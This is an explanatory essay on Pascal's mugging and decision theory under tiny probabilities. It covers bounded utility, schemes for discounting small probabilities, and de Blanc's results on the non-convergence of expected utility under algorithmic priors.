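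We can use Bostrom's units to calculate how low the cap has to be. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day and the agent values all happy days equally up to the cap. In the first row, the cap is then a billion happy days, or about 39,000 lives of seventy years, and the agent sees no benefit in a 40,000th life. In the third row, the cap is about 4 trillion lives, and the agent pays. For Pascal to refuse, the cap would have to be about 390 billion lives or lower. That figure is not absurd, but if the mugger's odds were slightly better, the cap would have to be lower still. A curve that flattens gradually towards the cap avoids the sudden stop but discounts lives sooner.

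*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay, argues for bounded utility. A commenter objected that a bound low enough to matter in practice looks like scope insensitivity, the failure to respond to how many people are affected, while a bound so large that it takes up-arrow notation to write is in practice the same as no bound. The author replied that he sets his bound above his hopes for humanity, though not wildly above them, and that the idea is for edge cases, not practical decisions.

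### Two kinds of bound

Suppose that saving x lives has a utility of x/(x + 1,000,000). Saving a million lives for certain is then worth 0.5. Saving a billion is worth 0.999, so a coin flip between saving a billion and saving none is worth 0.4995, and the agent chooses the certain million instead. The agent would refuse the flip for any number of lives, because the utility of saving them is always below 1.

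One explanation for the bound is that goodness has a limit, so that saving a billion lives is less than twice as good as saving a million. Another is that saving a billion is a thousand times as good, but the agent is so averse to risk that the utilities they use to choose between gambles have a limit. Beckstead and Thomas distinguish these two views, which recommend exactly the same choices. The difference matters only if there are facts about how much better one outcome is than another, apart from facts about which gambles are worth taking. They note that the philosopher John Broome thinks the question "how much better?" is at best ambiguous. If the question has to be defined in terms of expected value, there is no difference between the two views.

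The case for a limit on goodness comes partly from introspection. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes trying to imagine a perfect world and finding that improvements seem to approach an optimum, whether they add more happy people or make one person happier. Someone who cared only about the number of paper clips would have no such experience, because another paper clip would always help as much as the last. A commenter wondered whether the feeling merely reflects how quickly people get used to pleasure. Beckstead and Thomas allow that extra years might have bounded value for the person who lives them, though they are sceptical, and they find a limit much less plausible for other goods. They are most doubtful about a lower limit, since further years of a bad life do not seem to become less bad.

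Treating the bound as a limit on risk-taking leaves every life equally valuable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow utility to rise more slowly than goodness, and a bound is an extreme case of this. But the refused coin flip shows that it has to be very extreme. This explanation is also unavailable in Buchak's theory, where the risk function expresses attitudes to risk, so a bound on utility looks like a bound on goodness.

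### What a bounded agent gives up

Goodsell adapts an argument of McGee's, who doubted that utility is bounded even though he devised the bets against unbounded utility. A fair coin decides between two worlds, and n is a number of happy lives close to the limit:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | One happy person, who gets an extra chocolate bar | n people live happily and 99n die painlessly as babies |
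| No chocolate | The same person without the bar | All 100n people live happily |

The chocolate adds a little utility on heads. On tails, the other 99n lives add almost none, because the utility of n lives is already near the limit. So if n is large enough, the bounded agent chooses the chocolate, a choice Goodsell calls ridiculous.

In McGee's version, a bounded agent must at some point give up a thousand years of utter happiness in the distant future for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs observe that this version assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of the future holds. Goodsell's version does not need that assumption, because the chocolate and the babies are in different worlds. The result is the same for both kinds of bound, so calling it risk aversion does not make it easier to accept.

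A floor on utility causes a similar problem with losses. Suppose the floor is −1 and ten billion years of misery has a utility of −0.9999. The agent would rather take a 99.9% chance of 10⁸⁰ years of misery, with a 0.1% chance of none, than ten billion years for certain, because the gamble's expected utility is about −0.999.

Agents with bounded utility can favour long shots too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible. If the records are right, the world's utility is already near the upper bound, and a modest benefit for everyone alive might add only 10⁻¹². If the conspiracy theory is true, utility is much further from the bound, and helping a few people might add 10⁻⁴. Even if the theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true, helping the few has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred times as much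 as the modest benefit for everyone. The agent should therefore choose the option that helps only those few people, and only if the theory is true, which it almost certainly isn't. This resembles the objection about distant galaxies, with the past in place of the galaxy.

### Whether preferences may change to fit the axioms

Yudkowsky replied to McGee that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He said that he loves life without upper bound. To show this, he said he would take an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) over an 80.0001% chance of living N years, for any finite N.

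This preference rules out a bound on utility only with a further assumption about the value of eternal life. Suppose the utility of longer and longer finite lives approaches 1, and eternal life is also worth 1. The first option is then worth slightly less than 0.800001, and the second is better once N is large enough. But if eternal life is worth 1.0001, the first option is worth at least 0.80008 and is better for every N, even though utility is bounded. A simpler preference would make Yudkowsky's point. Suppose that for any finite life, someone would exchange it for a coin flip between some longer finite life and immediate death. Each longer life must then have at least twice the utility of the one before, so utility has no bound.

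Defenders of a bound answer that such a preference was never coherent. They hold that preferences come first, and that a utility function only summarises preferences that obey the axioms. If those axioms include Savage's P7, the function is bounded. Without P7, it is not guaranteed to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes correctly. They conclude that nobody ever had an unbounded utility function that ranked all such gambles correctly, so accepting a bound does not mean giving one up.

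Those who disagree can ask by what standard the preference is defective. If the standard is the person's own values, those include the love of longer life. A consistent set of values that omits something the person cares about is not obviously better than an inconsistent set that includes it. One could appeal to the person's preference for having consistent values, but that is one more preference to weigh against the rest.

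The charge of incoherence is too strong in any case. Yudkowsky's attitude to long lives violates none of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, and Goodsell's consistency proof shows that unbounded preferences can extend to infinite gambles without contradiction. Unbounded preferences do violate a countable principle such as P7. McGee conceded that nobody will ever face infinitely many bets, but thought it would be surprising if rationality were safe only because we make finitely many choices. That is a reason to want the countable principle, but it is hardly stronger than the reason to want 99n babies to live.

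### Where the bound comes from

Savage's theorem shows that the utilities of an agent who satisfies his axioms are bounded, but not where the bound lies. Russell and Isaacs find the usual arguments for a bound "generally underwhelming". It is unclear whether actual people have bounded utilities, and a theory of rationality should also cover possible people whose utilities are unbounded. A bound makes the mathematics more convenient, but that is no evidence about what anyone ought to want. Intuitions about enormous stakes are unreliable. In one experiment, people offered no more money to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000.

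An agent can look for a bound on their utility without considering tiny probabilities. If utility has a limit, some outcome is worth more than half of it, and an agent who has that outcome should refuse to stake it on a coin flip for any finite prize. An agent who thinks on reflection that this refusal is right has derived a bound from their values, but one who would accept the flip at every level and adopts a bound after meeting the mugger has chosen it to avoid the paradox. That choice may still be defensible as the least damaging repair, but it changes what the agent values, and the mugger's argument alone does not show that their original values were mistaken.

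### Impartiality and each person's prospects

A bound on total value conflicts with an attractive principle about people's interests, which Goodsell calls Anteriority. Under this principle, two prospects are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of existing in both and, given that they exist, the same chance of each level of welfare. Finite Anteriority restricts the principle to cases where only finitely many people might exist. Goodsell combines this restricted version with the impartial assumption that replacing one person with another at the same level of welfare makes an outcome no better or worse.

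Together they imply that utility has no bound. Suppose n happy people exist. One coin flip could decide whether Ann or Bob joins them. Another could decide whether both join or neither does. Ann and Bob each have a 1/2 chance of existing either way, so the two prospects are equally good. The first always leads to n + 1 people, and the second to n or n + 2. The step from n to n + 1 must therefore add as much utility as the step from n + 1 to n + 2. This holds for every n, so each happy life adds the same amount.

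An agent with bounded utility has to say that a prospect can be worse overall even though it is better for everybody. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* raises this objection, citing Kosonen, and one of Goodsell's cases illustrates it. Suppose a billion people are in danger, divided into groups of ten. One option saves one person from each group, chosen here by lottery. The other has a 1/2 chance of saving everyone. If the value of saving 100 million lives is already close to the upper limit of 1, the first option is worth nearly 1 and the second about 1/2. The agent therefore prefers the first, even though the second would raise each person's chance of survival from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2.

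Goodsell also has an argument against the full principle that applies whether or not utility is bounded. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ happy Saturnians. You must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ happy Jovians.

| Total people created | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
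| Chance if you set red | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Chance if you set blue | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Every possible Jovian and Saturnian has the same chance of existing either way, so by Anteriority the choice does not matter. But if more happy lives are better, setting red stochastically dominates setting blue. The argument does not depend on how much better they are, so it also works when utility is bounded. Goodsell keeps stochastic dominance and impartiality between people, and gives up Anteriority.

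This weakens the complaint against bounded agents, since nobody who accepts stochastic dominance can keep Anteriority in full. Stochastic dominance doesn't rule out the finite version, but Goodsell thinks that version is hard to motivate without also motivating the full one. He shows that it is consistent if each person's own utility has a bound and the total is the sum across people. Such a bound protects an agent from a mugger who promises one person an unimaginably good life, but not from one who promises to create more people.

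### Uncertainty about the bound

An agent who believes that utility is bounded may still be uncertain about it. If they handle this uncertainty by maximising expected utility, Beckstead and Thomas's argument from Harsanyi's theorem applies, and any positive weight on an unbounded theory makes them reckless.

The agent with a cap of 1 and a wallet worth 10⁻⁹ might still give a weight of one in a million to a theory on which value rises in proportion to the promise. If the probability that the mugger delivers is 10⁻¹⁶, the agent pays once the promise exceeds about 10¹³ units. Without the cap, the agent would have paid at 10⁷, so near-certainty in the bound only raises the required promise by a factor of a million.

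An agent who is certain that utility has a bound can still be reckless if they are unsure where it lies. Suppose they think the bound is 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and that each life below the bound is worth 1. Saving 2ᵏ lives then has an expected utility of k + 1, which grows slowly but without limit. At odds of one in a trillion, the mugger has to promise about 2 to the power of a trillion lives to outweigh one certain life, and up-arrow notation can easily express a number that large.

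The agent could rescale each theory so that its utilities run from 0 to 1 before averaging them. This works when the size of the cap is unknown, though a single life will then have different values under different theories. It fails for an unbounded theory, which has no finite range to rescale. Someone who adopted a bound to satisfy the axioms in every case must either exempt their own moral uncertainty from the axioms or give every unbounded theory a probability of zero. Beckstead and Thomas think it hard to justify having no credence in such theories, since many standard accounts of value are unbounded.

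## Ignoring very small probabilities

Small-probability discounting changes which possibilities count in an agent's decisions but, unlike a bound on utility, doesn't change what the agent values. Someone can place no upper limit on the value of a longer life and still refuse the mugger, because they give no weight to the tiny chance that he will keep his promise.

### Thresholds from Bernoulli to Monton

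Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in 1714, soon after he devised the St Petersburg gamble, as an answer to the puzzle it raised. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expectation (quoted in Kosonen 2022, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*), but he gave no exact threshold. Later in the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet based thresholds on death rates. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton based one on coin flips.

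| | Threshold | Basis | Value of the St Petersburg gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | About 13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's | About 17 |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | About 50 tails in a row | About 50 |

Bostrom's Pascal thinks the mugger has a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. This is below all three thresholds, so under any of them Pascal would keep his wallet, whatever the mugger promised. But if he put the chance at 1 in a quadrillion, it would be above Monton's threshold, and he could no longer ignore it under that rule.

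Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. In an extreme example from Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a flip of a biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings a thousand googolplex happy planets, and tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of excruciating pain. Even if Pascal accepts all 20 million offers, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. The expected gain is still a thousand happy planets, so he accepts every time, and people on Earth almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

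Expected utility theory also predicts that suffering, so Monton's argument depends on the judgement that a policy is irrational if it will almost certainly turn out badly. Anyone who defends expected utility by its long-run results will find it hard to reject that judgement.

Monton thinks rationality requires people to ignore very small probabilities. In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith made the weaker claim that rationality permits them to. Smith used the idea to give the Pasadena game a definite value. Once a player ignores the late flips, only finitely many terms remain, and their total is the same in any order. That total is about 0.73 with Buffon's threshold and 0.68 with Monton's. Smith also allowed that the threshold might not apply to prospects with finitely many outcomes. Pascal's deal has finitely many outcomes, so a rule with that restriction would not help Pascal.

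### One outcome or many

In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent deletes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1, and maximises expected utility.

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss 2022) describes a game in which this rule fails. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and a player receives a number of dollars chosen at random from the whole numbers from −1 to 2,000,000. The player can lose at most $1 and wins about $1 million on average, so the game is clearly worth playing. But each result has a probability of about 1 in 2 million, so a player who follows the rule must ignore them all.

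Lowering the threshold would help here, but not in every case. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a prize of a random length of happy life, between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so no positive threshold is low enough.

The same problem arises with ordinary outcomes if we describe them in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas consider a 1/2 chance of ten years of happy life. If those ten years are a single outcome, the rule recommends accepting the chance. If each way the years could go is a separate outcome, each may be so unlikely that the agent has to ignore them all. An online *Summary* of Kosonen's work on the far future gives a similar example. Extinction from a pandemic this century may be likely enough to count, while extinction from an asteroid on 4 January 2055 is not.

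Kosonen suggests treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. All the equally good ways of spending ten years then count as one outcome, and the agent adds their probabilities. This prevents irrelevant details from splitting one outcome into many. It doesn't help in Pruss's game, where every result is worth a different amount.

### Small risks add up

Suppose someone faces a million independent risks, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. With a threshold of one in a million, they ignore every one. But the chance that at least one occurs is

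1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.39.

A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post by Kaj Sotala, gives the example of a diet that slightly raises the risk of a million different diseases. Someone who ignores very small probabilities will see no reason to eat better if they consider each disease separately rather than the chance of getting at least one. If the diseases are equally bad, Kosonen's way of counting outcomes avoids this mistake by adding the risks together.

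That method helps less when the risks are spread across different people's choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it and a small cost to launch. If there are 10 million independent systems with a 1 in 2 million chance each, launching them all would be more than 99% likely to save the Earth. But an operator who ignores chances below one in a million won't launch, and if all the operators reason this way, the asteroid hits.

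The operators could instead consider their collective chance of success. Each operator's decision would then depend on how many other systems exist, including distant ones the operator can't influence. A commenter on the *Summary* also objects that a utilitarian should compare the results of the options available to them, and an operator with one system can't choose to launch 10 million.

The commenter who gave the diet example also describes an "Inverse Lottery" that exploits people who ignore small risks. Ten thousand people take tickets. Each receives $1, except for one randomly chosen person who must pay $20,000. Anyone who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance will take a ticket, even though it loses about $1 on average. The organiser collects $20,000, pays out $9,999 and keeps the rest.

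### Deleting outcomes or deleting states

Naive discounting also makes a tiny chance of $1 million exactly as good as no chance. An agent can avoid this by using small probabilities to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this isn't enough. In her example, the threshold is 3% and utility equals money.

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% | Value after deleting the $100 prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
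| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 | 0.50 × 10 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 5.05 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 | 0.49 × 10 ÷ 0.98 = 5.00 |

B is at least as good as A in every state and better in one, but the rule ranks A higher. Increasing the payoff from $10 to $100 lowers B's ranking because it moves 1% of the probability into an outcome that the agent ignores.

The agent might instead delete unlikely states. Both options then keep only the two 49% states, where they pay the same, and the tie-break favours B. However, the agent now has to decide what counts as one state. Kosonen's suggestion is to combine states whenever they lead to the same payoffs. She tests it with a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%:

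| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Option C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state with a probability of 2%, which is high enough to count. A is then worth $20, more than B, so the agent prefers A. When the agent compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of only 1%. The agent ignores it and prefers B, which is then worth $10, to C, which is worth $1. When the agent compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, so it ignores both. C is then worth $1 and A nothing, so the agent prefers C. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

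One way to avoid this cycle is to define the states by looking at all the available options together. With A, B and C available, the agent ignores numbers 1 and 2 and chooses B. But if C is withdrawn, the agent switches from B to A, even though it would not have chosen C anyway. Another way is to define the states separately for each option by comparing it with doing nothing. This brings back the earlier mistake, in which an improvement made an option look worse.

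### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas propose a better version, called tail discounting. The agent first orders an option's payoffs from worst to best. A payoff is in the left tail if the chance of getting it or a worse one is below the threshold, and in the right tail if the chance of getting it or a better one is below the threshold. The agent compares expected values given that the payoff is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. If a payoff straddles the edge of a tail, the agent cuts off only part of its probability.

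In Pruss's game, this removes only a few of the smallest and largest prizes, and the game is still worth about $1 million. In the example with the $100 prizes, the agent removes 3% of the probability from each end:

- For A, the top 3% consists of the 1% chance of $100 and 2% of the chance of $10.
- For B, it consists of the 2% chance of $100 and 1% of the chance of $10.
- Both options keep a 48% chance of $10 out of a remaining 94%, so each is worth about $5.11. The tie-break then correctly favours B.

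Tail discounting lets Pascal ignore the mugger's offer only if he has no other realistic chance of an outcome as good as the one the mugger promises. If he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to an equally good afterlife, a payoff of that size is no longer in the right tail, so tail discounting no longer lets him ignore the offer. Kosonen describes a version that avoids this by considering only gains and losses relative to the status quo, but it must sometimes violate stochastic dominance because it ignores the background uncertainty that can make a long shot better overall.

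The threshold also makes tail discounting timid in an especially abrupt way. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Yet if payoffs have unbounded value, then for any sure payoff, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff is better. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such a gamble is almost as objectionable as one with a chance of exactly 1 in 100,000.

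In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, leads either to fanatical choices like those of expected utility theory or to cyclic preferences. A discounter needs such a procedure because some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, none of which anyone should ignore. Kosonen's random-number example shows how a cycle can arise, and Pascal's belief in an afterlife shows how a discounter can end up paying the mugger. A discounter could avoid both problems only by giving up a precise procedure, and would then have no rule to apply in every case.

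### A reversal when prospects are mixed

Tail discounting also violates independence. In another of Kosonen's examples, an agent chooses between getting nothing for certain and a coin flip that wins $1 or loses $1 million. Under tail discounting, the agent sensibly turns down the coin flip.

Now suppose there is only a 2% chance that the agent will face this choice, and otherwise they receive $1. With a threshold of 1.5%, the two plans compare as follows:

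| Probability | 1% | 1% | 98% | Tail-discounted value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to take nothing | $0 | $0 | $1 | about $0.995 | $0.98 |
| Plan to flip the coin | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 | $1 | −$9,999.01 |

The loss now has a probability of 1%, so the agent ignores it and prefers to plan on the coin flip. It would do the same even if the flip risked a billion dollars. Any positive threshold allows a similar reversal, because mixing a gamble with a sure prize can make the chance of a loss as small as one likes.

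This reversal exposes the agent to the money pump against violations of independence. A resolute agent could escape the pump by sticking to the original plan, but would then have to risk $1 million on a coin flip to win $1. Kosonen thinks this is unreasonable even for someone who usually sticks to plans. She adds that the agent would agree in advance to lock in the coin flip, which seems irrational even if nobody is trying to exploit them.

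A defender could answer that calling the lock-in irrational assumes the agent was wrong to prefer the second plan. But that preference is hard to defend even apart from the lock-in, since the agent accepts a 1% chance of losing $1 million for an equal chance of gaining $1.

### A lifetime of deals

Sotala proposes setting the threshold by asking how often an event is likely to happen over a lifetime of similar choices. He imagines someone offering to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, with a 10⁻²¹ probability of keeping the promise. A person who accepted one such deal every second for sixty years would make about 1.9 billion deals. The probability that none of the promises would be kept is 0.999999999998.

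In general, if a person can make L deals with probability p, Sotala suggests ignoring the payoff when L × p is below some number R. He illustrates this with a life of 1,000 units of time and R = 1:

| Action | Time per attempt | Chance of paying off | Expected number of payoffs | Expected utility per attempt | Lifetime total under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 333 | 2 | 2,000 |
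| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | about 3 in a trillion | 10 to the power of Graham's number | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1/100 | 2 | 20 | 4,000 |

Graham's number is a finite number too large to write out in ordinary notation. Action B has by far the highest expected utility, but it will almost certainly never pay off, so the rule selects C. This choice depends on the length of the life. In a life of 400 units of time, C would pay off only 0.8 times on average, so the rule would select A.

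Sotala admits that he doesn't know how to choose R. A value of 1 is probably too high, because it would imply that people shouldn't wear seat belts. The commenter who described the Inverse Lottery replies that choosing a lower value just defines the mugging away. The commenter also objects that the cutoff is abrupt. For someone who lives 80 years, a near-infinite disaster that happens every 79.99 years would dominate every decision, while one that happens every 80.01 years would not matter at all. Gradually reducing the weight given to rarer events only moves the jump, because a large enough stake outweighs everything else as soon as it has any weight.

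A more promising reply is that wearing a seat belt is part of a policy of avoiding many small risks, which together are likely to matter, whereas a policy of paying muggers will almost certainly never help. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly treats seat belts as a way to reduce a person's overall risk, and denies that wearing them justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge payoff.

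This explains why people should take small risks seriously when there are many of them, but it leaves open whose choices to count. Sotala himself asks whether the relevant lifetime is that of a person or a species. At Pascal's odds of 10⁻¹⁶, one person making a deal every second for sixty years would expect about 0.0000002 payoffs. Eight billion people doing the same would expect about 1,500. So Pascal should ignore the offer if he counts only his own choices, but consider it if he counts everyone's.

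### Leaving out what one knows to be false

Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) gives a different reason for ignoring some possibilities. Hong treats an agent's knowledge as certain, so if Pascal knows that the mugger has no magical powers, he should give the mugger's promise no weight, however large the reward.

This explains why the mugger's promise deserves less attention than an ordinary risk. It also seems at first sight to avoid a fixed numerical threshold. But it solves the St Petersburg problem only if a player can know that a long run of tails won't happen. Many philosophers deny that people can know such things about chance events. They think, for example, that nobody knows before the draw that a particular lottery ticket will lose.

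If people can know such things, Kosonen argues, there must be some probability at which a belief becomes likely enough to count as knowledge. That probability may be vague or depend on the context, but it brings back both a threshold and the splitting problem. In Pruss's game, a player who knew of each number that it wouldn't come up would have ruled out every possible result.

Kosonen also shows that learning new facts can reverse someone's preference. Suppose one lottery ticket pays a large prize for matching all seven numbers, and another pays a modest prize for matching at least five. Someone might know that the first ticket will lose without knowing that the second will, and so value only the second. If they then learn that they have matched five numbers, they no longer know that the first ticket will lose, and may want to swap. This exposes them to the same kind of money pump as other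 discounters.

### What could justify a threshold

Monton thinks the threshold is subjective and can differ between people, within reason. Kosonen finds this plausible for personal preferences but less so in ethics, where the question is which prospect is better. Beckstead and Thomas mention, without pressing it, the possibility that the threshold is vague because it is also vague which long shots are objectionable. In one chapter, Kosonen argues that people must discount small probabilities somewhere to avoid the fate of expected utility maximisers, but she later concludes that every version of discounting she examines has significant problems.

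Treating the threshold as vague makes it less embarrassing that nobody can say exactly where it lies, but it doesn't prevent reversals. As long as some probabilities clearly count and others clearly don't, mixing prospects can move a serious risk from one group to the other.

A principled threshold for ignoring small probabilities would need a justification that doesn't depend on how someone describes the outcomes. One commenter on Sotala's post suggests that at least one of the world's roughly 10 billion people is probably completely deluded. Nobody can be sure they aren't that person, so the commenter sees little reason to worry about probabilities below 1 in 10 billion. Another commenter replies that people should ignore the possibility of undetectable insanity because they can't predict which choices would help if they were insane. That reason would apply even if such insanity were much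 more likely.

Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* instead argues that people rarely have evidence precise enough to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ from one of 10⁻²⁰, and that it seems unwise to let a decision depend on that difference. This is a good reason to distrust Pascal's exact figure. However, imprecise evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than zero, and the higher ones may justify paying. The argument also doesn't apply when the probabilities are known exactly, as they are for the flips of a fair coin in the St Petersburg gamble.

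## Whether an algorithm can compute the best choice in every case

Bounds and thresholds change the standard by which an agent judges its options, but the agent still needs a decision procedure. If the standard is expected utility, a procedure that works in every case would be a program that always returns an option with the highest expected utility.

A function is computable if some program halts with the right output on every input. Some programs run forever on some inputs, and no program can determine in every case whether another will halt. Most of the results below depend on this limit, known as the halting problem.

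A hypothesis about the world can also be a computable function that takes an action and returns its result. We can give every such hypothesis a nonzero probability by listing all possible programs and assigning program i a weight of 1/2ⁱ. The probability of each hypothesis is then proportional to the total weight of the programs that compute it. Solomonoff induction uses a similar prior.

### Payoffs that outgrow every penalty

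Agents with a prior like this cannot combine it with unbounded utility, as de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved. In his setting, an agent chooses a number as its action, and the environment returns a number as the result. The agent has tried finitely many actions, and it gives positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. The theorem has two further conditions:

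- Some computable rule gives each program a floor. If the program computes a hypothesis that fits the data, the floor is positive and the hypothesis is at least that probable.
- The utilities, ignoring their signs, are at least as large as the values of some computable function that has no upper limit.

The prior need not be computable. Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried action does not converge. If no utility is negative, the sum is infinite for every such action.

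Yudkowsky's mugger could raise his stake enormously by adding a few symbols, and the proof generalises this trick to programs. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for the action in question, leaving out programs that never halt. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. If it exceeded some computable function only finitely often, we could add a constant to that function and get a computable function F that is always larger than B. But we can write a program that looks up its own position p in the list and returns F(p). This program is one of the first p, so B(p) is at least F(p), which is a contradiction.

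The rest of the proof converts these numbers into payoffs:

1. Take whichever of the first j programs returns B(j).
2. Turn it into a hypothesis that agrees with every result so far and gives each untried action a utility of at least B(j) in size. The conversion is mechanical, so we can compute the new program's position in the list from the old one's.
3. Let 1/q(j) be the lowest positive floor among the hypotheses built in this way from the first j programs. The function q is computable, and the new hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j).
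4. B(j) is larger than q(j) for infinitely many j. Each time, the hypothesis adds a term of size greater than 1 to the expected utility.

A series with infinitely many such terms cannot settle on a finite total.

The mismatch appears early in the list. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, a 1,000-bit program has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹, but 1,000 bits are more than enough for a program that returns 3^^^^3. A harsher penalty, such as dividing by a tower of exponents for each extra bit, only delays the problem, because the penalty is still computable and B eventually outgrows it. For computable utility functions, de Blanc concludes that expected utilities converge if and only if utility is bounded.

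### An apparent counterexample

Suppose that under hypothesis n every untried action yields a utility of n, and that hypothesis n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. Each hypothesis is computable and has positive probability, and the utilities have no upper bound, yet every untried action has an expected utility of 2.

This does not refute the theorem, because the agent has left out almost every hypothesis that fits its data. For example, its list omits the hypothesis that one untried action yields 5 and the others yield 4. That hypothesis is computable and fits the results as well as the hypothesis that every untried action yields 4.

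Adding the missing functions with small probabilities would not be enough. A short program computes the hypothesis that every untried action yields a utility of 3^^^^3, and that hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 2 to the power of 3^^^^3 on the list. To set a floor below that probability, a rule would have to compute the utility the program assigns. It would have to do the same for every other program, including those that never halt, which no computable rule can do.

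The floor is therefore the condition most open to dispute. It requires a minimum probability for a program's hypothesis before anyone knows whether the program computes a hypothesis at all. An agent can avoid the theorem by giving up the floor, for example by assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that would yield more utility. It can also assign zero probability to some computable hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics will fail on a single day next year. But then no evidence could persuade it that such a hypothesis was true.

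### Repeated interaction

An agent that acts only once is a poor model of most decision makers. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, extended the result to an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving forever. This agent evaluates policies, which specify an action for every possible history, and its utility depends on the whole sequence of perceptions. He assumes that a program can certify, from the start of some sequences, that their utility exceeds a given level, and that such sequences exist for every level, however high.

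Every policy's expected utility is then either undefined or plus infinity. If the agent's possible losses are unlimited in the same way, every policy's expected utility is either undefined or minus infinity. When both conditions hold, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The environments that cause the problem do not respond to the agent's actions. Each one repeats the perceptions so far and then produces a fixed sequence of perceptions that the agent values enormously. To find a suitable sequence, the proof uses a program that alternates among the calculations for all the candidates, running each for more and more steps, so that a calculation that never ends cannot block the search.

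Colyvan's relative expectation, which sums the differences between two options state by state, fails after a small change to the construction. It might cancel out these recordings, since they play whatever the agent does. But for each recording there is also an environment that plays it only if the agent's next action is A, and another that plays it only if the next action is B. Both kinds are computable and fit the data, so the sum of differences has infinitely many large positive terms and infinitely many large negative ones.

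De Blanc thinks that perhaps his most questionable assumption is that utility depends on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about how they perceive their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. Pascal would never perceive the mugger's victims, so the theorem as stated does not cover an agent that cares about them.

But the same argument works if each hypothesis is a program that generates a whole world and the agent values every happy person in it equally. A short program can generate a world with B(j) happy people, most of whom the agent will never meet. So expected utilities still don't converge when the agent cares about the world instead of its perceptions.

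### Why a bound is not enough

With bounded utility every option has an expected utility, but a program still cannot always find the highest. Two options are enough to show this. Option A is worth exactly 1/2. The value of option B depends on a given program:

| What the program does | Value of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Halts at step n with output 1 | 1/2 + 1/2ⁿ | B |
| Halts at step n with output 0 | 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ | A |
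| Never halts | 1/2 | Either |

All values lie between 0 and 1, and there is always a best option. We can calculate the value of B as precisely as we like. For example, if the program has not halted after 20 steps, the value of B is within one millionth of 1/2.

Suppose a program, the chooser, always picked a best option. It would pick B for every program that halts with output 1 and A for every program that halts with output 0. It would thus separate these two sets of programs, which no program can do. The proof uses a program D that runs the chooser on the choice defined by D itself. If the chooser picks B, D halts with output 0, which makes A the best choice. If the chooser picks A, D halts with output 1, which makes B the best choice. The chooser is wrong about D in both cases, so no program can always pick a best option.

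The program's behaviour is mathematically determined, so the example involves no chance, let alone tiny probabilities, and it has no enormous payoffs. When the program halts with output 0, A is the better of two certain outcomes. So a procedure that must always return an option cannot satisfy even dominance in every case.

An algorithm can, however, always choose an option whose value is within a fixed margin of the best. It estimates the value of each option to within half the margin and picks the highest estimate. For a margin of one millionth, the algorithm runs the program for 20 steps. If the program has not halted by then, either option is within the margin.

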